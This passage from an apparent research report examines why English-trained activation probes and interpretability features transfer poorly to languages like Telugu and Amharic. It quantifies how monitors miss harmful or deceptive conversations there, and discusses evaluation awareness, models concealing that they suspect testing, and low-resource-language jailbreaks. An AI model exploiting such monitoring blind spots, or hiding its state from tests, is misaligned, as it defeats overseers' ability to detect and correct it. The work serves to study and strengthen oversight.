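| Language | Average distance from the other 16 | Share of collected text | Share of training text | Native probe accuracy |
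|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.397 | 0.76% | 1.01% | 0.493 |
| Basque | 0.310 | 0.006% | 0.43% | 0.755 |
| Urdu | 0.307 | 0.08% | 0.55% | 0.433 |
| Hindi | 0.302 | 0.21% | 1.40% | 0.375 |
| Arabic | 0.302 | 0.75% | 0.99% | 0.497 |

These are also five of the six languages with the smallest shares of the training text, so a shortage of data fits the failures about as well as distance does. Basque fits neither explanation, because its probe works even though it is the second most distant language and has the least data.

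The study of persona directions gives some support to the view that training data matters more than language distance. Yoo and colleagues ran a regression with both web share and lexical distance, which measures how much a language's basic vocabulary differs from English. Only web share predicted how similar a language's persona direction was to the English one once both were included. Each language appears only once in this comparison, which avoids the problem of counting pairs. But lexical distance covers only vocabulary, and a language can share many words with English while having quite different grammar.

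The gap between the two Serbian scripts is harder to attribute to language distance, because only the alphabet differs. Karne bases the training-data explanation on Serbian's share of Common Crawl pages, which is 0.2% to 0.27%, and a 2016 estimate that about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. The explanation is plausible, but the 70% figure does not describe the training data of the model Karne tested.

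### Web share as a substitute for the training mix

Aziz and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl as a proxy for its share of the training data, because developers rarely publish the mix of languages they train on. The two shares can differ greatly, even for a model trained entirely on Common Crawl text. XGLM was such a model, according to *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021), but Facebook reweighted the languages, raising Finnish from 1.0% of the collected text to 6.8% of the training text and lowering English from 49% to 33%. Finnish had the most accurate native probe in Rahbar's experiment, at 0.901.

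The reweighting also affects whether the amount of training data seems to explain the results. Catalan and Bulgarian, where the probes worked, made up 2.9% and 3.9% of the training text, compared with about 1% for Turkish and Arabic, which fits this explanation well. The amounts of text Facebook collected before reweighting count against it, because there was less text in Catalan and Bulgarian than in Turkish or Arabic.

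### Tokenizer fertility

Fertility is the number of tokens a text needs per word. When a tokenizer splits a word into many tokens, the model has to combine them before it can represent the word's meaning, so high fertility could delay or weaken the signal that an English probe reads. Balani and Panda divided the number of tokens in each translated prompt by the number of words in the English original. By this measure, fertility for Qwen2.5 7B ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu.

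They then used partial correlations to try to separate fertility from resource tier as explanations for the drop in AUROC between easy and hard negatives. A partial correlation subtracts from each of two quantities the part that a control variable predicts, then correlates what is left. One control was chrF, their measure of translation quality.

| Correlation with the drop in AUROC | Qwen2.5 7B | Aya Expanse 8B |
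|---|---|---|
| Resource tier, controlling for chrF | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Resource tier, controlling for chrF and fertility | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Fertility, controlling for chrF and resource tier | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Balani and Panda report the first row as significant, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.032. These values match a calculation that makes no allowance for the control variable. Allowing for it gives borderline values of 0.056 and 0.049. The correlations in the other two rows are not significant, but with only nine languages, that doesn't show that tier or fertility has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.28 runs from roughly −0.60 to 0.85.

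The tiers are also ambiguous because Balani and Panda based them on the training data of NLLB, the model that translated the prompts. A low tier may therefore indicate poor translation as well as a shortage of text in Qwen's training data, and the translation metric chrF misses some of the errors that matter most.

Hindi is an exception to the fertility explanation, at least in Qwen. It needs 5.34 tokens per English word, slightly more than Amharic's 5.16, but its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Balani and Panda also treat Hindi as an exception in Aya, but the evidence there is much weaker because Hindi's fertility is less than half of Amharic's (3.93 compared with 8.06).

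A deeper difficulty is that fertility partly results from data share. Developers usually build a tokenizer from text similar to the model's training data, so a language that is rare in that text gets few tokens of its own. Fertility may then be a better indicator of the real training mix than a resource tier is. Suppose the amount of training text is the only cause of the drop and has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Suppose also that the amount of text has a correlation of 0.8 with tier and 0.9 with low fertility, and that nothing else connects these quantities. The strength of the partial correlation between tier and the drop, controlling for fertility, is then

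(0.72 − 0.81 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.81²)(1 − 0.72²)) ≈ 0.34

The partial correlation between fertility and the drop, controlling for tier, is 0.61. Fertility would look like the stronger cause even though it had no effect of its own. These values are close to Balani and Panda's, so their analysis can't distinguish an effect of tokenization from an effect of data.

Yoo and colleagues studied more languages but had the same problem. The similarity of persona directions correlated more strongly with tokenizer fertility (−0.875) than with web share (0.774). In a regression that included both, each still predicted similarity, but only web share predicted the length of the direction. They tested lexical distance and fertility in separate regressions, so they never compared all three explanations at once.

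Across Karne's sentences, the difference in token count between the two Serbian scripts had almost no relation to how many features the two versions shared, which counts against tokenization as a cause. However, this result concerns the overlap of whole feature sets, not how often individual features missed a sentence.

### Safety training as a separate cause

A model can learn a language well from ordinary text and still receive few or no examples of refusing harmful requests in that language. This shortage matters for refusal and harmfulness directions, which safety training may create or strengthen. It cannot explain Rahbar's results, because XGLM had no safety training.

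Findings differ on how far safety training carries over to other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training only on English does not make a model safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm, and that safety transfers better between related languages such as Polish and Czech. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), 23.4% of attacks on Qwen3 8B using MultiJail prompts still succeeded after safety training in only high-resource languages. By contrast, *How I Aligned Your Model* reports nearly as large gains in languages absent from its safety training as in those included. That training covered several languages, which may be why it carried over better.

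These studies measured models' answers, which can change without a comparable change in the activations. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained models further on harmless data in nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose up to fourfold in some settings. Training in other languages often changed internal representations less than training in English did, but it still pushed models towards complying or refusing too often. A low refusal rate in Thai is therefore poor evidence that an English probe will fail in Thai.

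Comparing a base model with its safety-trained version would help show whether safety training causes poor transfer. If an English harmfulness probe already transferred badly to Swahili in the base model, safety training could not have caused the poor transfer. If the problem appeared only after safety training, researchers could add Swahili safety examples to the training data and see whether transfer improved.

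### Models trained to separate the causes

Researchers can separate the effects of these causes by training their own models. *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) called for models trained from scratch with different language proportions, because its results varied between existing models for reasons it could not explain. A few such experiments now exist, but none has tested how well English probes transfer.

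Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the training data and kept the tokenizer fixed. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and examined them with dictionaries similar to sparse autoencoders. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers responded to several languages whatever the mix, even in a model trained without any English. Shared features evidently don't require English to dominate the data. But even in the most unequal mix, each of the other languages had 2.5% of the text, far more than Swahili's 0.37% in XGLM, so the experiment can't show what happens when a language is very scarce.

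It also matters whether an experiment changes a language's share of the training data or its amount of text. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates the two in models with 1.1 billion parameters. Adding English until it made up 60% of the total did not harm performance in other languages when their amount of text stayed the same. The harm in low-resource languages may therefore come from having little text rather than a small share, but this result concerns prediction and benchmark scores, not probes, steering vectors or dictionary features.

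In *Alignment without Transfer*, Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) varied the tokenizer instead. They trained 39 models with 1 billion parameters each, using the same five languages. Each model was trained on one of these languages alone or on equal parts English and one other. All the tokenizers had 64,000 tokens, but one divided them among 419 languages and others among 20, five or two. Like Ravisankar and colleagues, they measured how often a sentence's activation was closest to that of its own translation.

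Better tokenizers raised this measure substantially in the first nine of 16 layers. For English and German, it first reached 90% at layer 10 with the two-language tokenizer and at layer 13 with the 419-language one. Tokenization therefore affects how similar languages look inside a model. A better tokenizer also fits more text into the same number of tokens, which could itself improve the model, but von Rad and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the effect remains among models of equal quality. In the later layers, similarity was already high with every tokenizer, so a probe that reads those layers might gain little from a better one.

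Some differences between languages remained even with equal token counts and better tokenizers. Von Rad and colleagues identified the neurons that mattered most for recalling a fact in one language, switched them off, and measured the damage to recalling the same fact in the other. They subtracted the damage from switching off neurons for unrelated facts, then divided the result by the damage from switching off the second language's own neurons. This ratio was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic with the 419-language tokenizer, and 0.56 and 0.33 with the two-language tokenizers. Arabic remained well below French, so neither data share nor vocabulary fully explains the gap. French and Arabic differ in both script and structure, and the experiment does not separate the effects of each.

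The "transfer" in the paper's title refers to how much adding text in one language improves a model's predictions in another, which is different from probe transfer. The tokenizer barely affected this improvement.

Differences in language structure may be less of an obstacle when each language has plenty of text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes models trained separately on single languages. A rotation fitted between their activations transferred facts, such as a country's capital, from an English model to French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese ones. This worked in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% when the activation came from the same model. English and Japanese models can therefore develop similar internal structure without shared training. But an English probe would still need the rotation to work in the Japanese model, so shared training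 may matter mainly because it aligns the directions.

The models from Harrasse and colleagues and from von Rad and colleagues are public and cover the same five languages. Researchers could train an English probe and a native probe on each model and compare them layer by layer. Differences between the Harrasse models would show the effect of the data mix, and differences between the von Rad models would show the effect of the tokenizer.

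Separating the effects of data scarcity and distance from English requires training new models. Researchers could train four with the same tokenizer and the same amount of English, one for each combination of Dutch at 0.1% or 10% of the training text and Turkish at 0.1% or 10%. English-derived probes should do much better at 10% in both languages if scarcity is the main cause, and better in Dutch than in Turkish at equal shares if distance is. Dutch and Turkish also differ in other ways, so the test would need several languages close to English and several distant ones.

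Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to choose languages in existing models that break the usual link between distance from English and amount of training data. Korean and Thai differ greatly from English in structure but make up 8.1% and 4.4% of XGLM's training text. Rahbar could not include them because their verbs do not agree with the subject in person or number, but a study that probes for a property such as truth could include them.

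## What an English-only audit can establish

The causes of poor transfer are hard to separate, but an auditor can measure whether a probe works in Telugu without knowing why. This matters because AI companies now use internal probes and features to audit models' behaviour, often before release, and to monitor their conversations with users. If an English audit finds that a model deceives its users, that finding holds regardless of how the model behaves in Telugu. A finding of no deception applies to Telugu only if the audit's tools can detect deception in that language.

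### Probes and features in current use

Probes make attractive monitors because they save computation by reading activations that the model has already produced. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, estimates how much. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. On requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the probes withstood jailbreaks about as well as fine-tuned classifiers. The researchers set every threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

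Google DeepMind developed probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and that training directly on long inputs cost more than ten times as much for similar results. If a probe can fail on longer text of the same kind, its performance in another language needs to be tested separately.

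*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that both companies first run a probe that takes little compute, then pass suspicious cases to a language model. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its internal traffic. In its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the lowest layer of monitoring, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. *Rogue AI Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the probes as checking every token the model generates. If a reviewer receives only the cases that a probe flags, it cannot catch the Telugu cases that the probe misses, even if it reads Telugu well.

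Audits use a wider range of internal tools. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. A model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Anthropic team steered the model to reduce this awareness and help with the audit.

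Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 together for an audit of the model (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

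Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 also measured evaluation awareness internally. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the procedure from the system card, the safety report released with the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

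Companies will probably depend more on such tools as models do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as a reason for urgency and notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, although Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

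### What published results say about language

None of the headline figures above is broken down by language. A threshold that gives a 0.1% refusal rate across a mixed collection of conversations may give a much higher or lower rate on the Telugu ones, and a 43% average could hide large differences between languages. A developer may have tested each language and published the results elsewhere, or not at all, so a missing breakdown doesn't show that the tests weren't run. But a Telugu speaker can't tell from the headline figure alone whether the result holds in Telugu.

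In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran all their deception experiments in English. They describe transfer to other languages as an open question, particularly where sentence structure or cultural norms about deception differ. They also warn that detection methods can create false confidence.

Their English results show how narrow a deception probe can be. They trained a standard probe on Gemma 2 9B by contrasting activations under instructions to be honest and to be deceptive, then tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice among three layers. Even an accurate translation of the instructions might therefore change a native probe considerably.

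Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, measured what auditors need to detect lies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the probe, but not the language. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, while more data and larger probes helped modestly. Data may matter more in a multilingual audit, because the auditor needs labelled examples in every language. More generally, the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

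### How a quiet monitor gives false assurance

On the scale that cheema quotes, a score of 1 means that a state is "absent from the readouts". A state can get this score either because the model lacks it or because the tools fail to detect it in the language of the transcript.

Balani and Panda's hard-negative results for Qwen2.5 7B show how large the effect could be. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, and that each language has its own threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless conversations. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and the detection rate is

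Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

The last column of the table shows how many alarms the monitor would raise in 10,000 conversations if 100 of them were harmful.

| Language | AUROC | Harmful conversations detected | Alarms, with 100 harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.997 | 94% | 193 |
| Telugu | 0.791 | 12% | 111 |
| Amharic | 0.561 | 2% | 101 |

If none of the conversations were harmful, the monitor would still raise about 100 false alarms. That count would vary by about 10 from one sample to the next, so the auditor could not distinguish the Amharic result from a sample with no harmful conversations, and could barely distinguish the Telugu result from one. An auditor who assumed the English detection rate applied in Telugu would estimate that 0.12% of the conversations were harmful, about an eighth of the true rate.

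Pooling the languages hides the problem. If 95% of harmful conversations are in English and 5% in Telugu, overall detection is

0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.12 ≈ 0.90

Out of 1,000 harmful conversations, 950 in English and 50 in Telugu, the monitor misses about 56 of the English ones and 44 of the Telugu ones. About 44% of the misses are therefore in Telugu, although only 5% of the harmful conversations are.

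If an audit reports only false positives, the language the monitor handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated. Suppose the auditor uses the English threshold everywhere and Telugu scores are 1.5 standard deviations lower, as in the earlier offset example. The monitor would wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless Telugu conversations, but it would detect only 0.4% of the harmful ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports the same problem in text-based moderation.

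### Testing each deployed language

A developer can start by listing the languages in its traffic, including mixed-language text and languages written in another script. Traffic shares understate the risk from deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the language. Sabadin and colleagues recount that in 2023, researchers translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which raised the prompts' success rate at bypassing a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. If attackers in the example switched languages until half the harmful conversations were in Telugu, the same monitor would detect 53% of all harmful conversations instead of 90%. The list should therefore include any language in which the model can give useful help, even if few people use it.

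For each language, the auditor should compare the English probe with a native probe at the same layer and on the same examples. If only the English probe's threshold is wrong, the developer can reset it. If only the native probe works, the developer can deploy it or map activations between languages. If both fail, the developer should use another kind of monitor.

The harmless examples should include requests that closely resemble harmful ones, because even the Amharic probe looked good when the harmless examples were everyday instructions. Native speakers should check that the labels still fit the translated examples, and should write some of the examples. Testing a deception probe also requires having the model answer in the target language, because a translated transcript may not reproduce the internal state the model had when it gave the original answer.

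Other internal tools need equivalent tests. An SAE feature may be inactive on a third of the relevant sentences, as happened with Serbian Cyrillic in the deepest layer Karne tested, so auditors can't rely on its label alone. For tools that turn activations into text, researchers could compare the descriptions and the reconstruction error across translations of the same conversation. Where an audit steers a model against evaluation awareness, the auditor should check that awareness falls in each language. Otherwise, the model might behave well in Thai because it recognised the test.

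The report should give missed cases and false alarms for each language at the threshold the developer actually uses, and the number of examples. If the monitor has several stages, the report should also give results for the whole system, since a strong reviewer may correct a probe's false alarms but not its misses.

Finally, the auditor should name the languages the conclusion covers and list the others as untested, so that readers can tell what it excludes. For example, "We found no deception" could become "We found no deception in English conversations, where the monitor detected 94% of test cases with 1% false alarms."

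### How many examples a test needs

Suppose a monitor detects all 300 harmful examples in a language. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. When a monitor misses none of n examples, the upper bound on its miss rate is roughly 3/n. With only 25 examples, a perfect score is still consistent with a miss rate as high as about 11%.

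Finding a serious failure takes far fewer examples. With 20 harmful examples, a monitor that detects 94% would catch about 19, and one that detects 12% would catch two or three. A developer that can't get 300 reviewed examples in every language can therefore still identify the languages where the English probe largely fails.

To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 harmless examples with no false alarms. Showing that it is below 0.1%, the rate used in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, takes about 3,000. An auditor can easily collect that many ordinary conversations, but would struggle to collect that many harmless Amharic examples that closely resemble harmful ones.

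These figures assume independent examples. Three hundred prompts made from 30 templates may provide little more information than 30 prompts, because a probe that fails on one prompt from a template will often fail on the others. Sabadin and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole templates when they estimate uncertainty.

Testing many languages also produces apparent gaps by chance. Suppose a monitor detects exactly 90% of harmful examples in each of 11 languages, and the auditor uses 100 examples per language. Each measured rate would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the best and worst languages would differ by about 9.5 points on average. Sabadin and colleagues propose making the gap between the best- and worst-served languages a headline result, but show that chance inflates the raw gap in this way. Similarly, to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% in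 every one of 20 languages, the auditor would need about 600 harmful examples per language with no misses.

### Alternatives to an English-derived monitor

One option is to translate each conversation into English and apply the English probe to the translation. This could work much better than applying the probe directly to Telugu. Suppose translation makes 11% of harmful requests look harmless. At 1% false alarms, detection would be

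0.89 × 0.94 + 0.11 × 0.01 ≈ 0.84

That is well below the English rate but seven times the direct Telugu rate. Translation errors might be more common for requests with misleading wording, which are the ones that need care. The developer also has to run a translator and then run the original model again on the English text, so the method loses most of the compute savings of a probe and adds a delay.

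Translation is better suited to detecting harmful requests than deception. A harmful request is still harmful when translated accurately. Deception also depends on what the model was computing when it answered in Telugu, and rerunning the model on an English translation of the transcript may not recreate that computation.

A probe trained on several languages takes no more compute to run than an English one. The main expense is labelled data, and machine-translated labels introduce errors. Some evidence suggests that multilingual training helps. Datta and colleagues narrowed the gap in hallucination detection by adding target-language examples, and Aziz and colleagues found that a direction derived from ten high-resource languages was also useful in low-resource ones. A multilingual probe still needs testing in any language it wasn't trained on.

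Text-based classifiers don't depend on the monitored model's activations, and a developer can choose one with better language coverage. Their disadvantages are cost and uneven quality. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent multilingual guard models, in 11 languages. The test messages often used the same alarming words for different purposes, such as a slur used to attack someone or to express solidarity. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. These tests concern different harms from the probe experiments, so they don't show that probes are better, but a developer who replaces a probe with a text classifier still needs to test it in each language.

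Another possibility is to ask the monitored model itself. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

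Self-assessment may adapt to new languages better than a fixed English direction, because the model can use everything it understands about the conversation. However, these percentages measure agreement with another classifier, and the two would still agree if both missed the same harm in Amharic. The method is also a poor choice for detecting deception, since a model that deceives users might misreport its own behaviour.

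Prompted probing combines the two approaches by giving the model a written description of the monitoring task and then applying a trained linear probe to the resulting activations (Tillman and Mossing, 2025, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*). An English description placed after a Telugu conversation might make the final activations more like those the probe was trained on, though it would require some extra computation. Researchers could test this with the same Telugu examples they use for the ordinary probe.

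A developer can use different methods for different languages. Suppose 1% of traffic is in Telugu, and a probe currently sends about 1% of all conversations to a language-model reviewer. Sending every Telugu conversation to the reviewer would roughly double its workload, whereas sending all traffic would multiply it by 100. Loosening the Telugu threshold until the probe flags 10% of harmless conversations would raise its detection rate only from 12% to 45%. For Amharic, the same change would give a detection rate of 14%, hardly better than reviewing a random tenth of conversations. Where the English probe is this weak and the language is a small part of the traffic, it is probably better to skip the probe and review every conversation in that language, provided the reviewer works in it.
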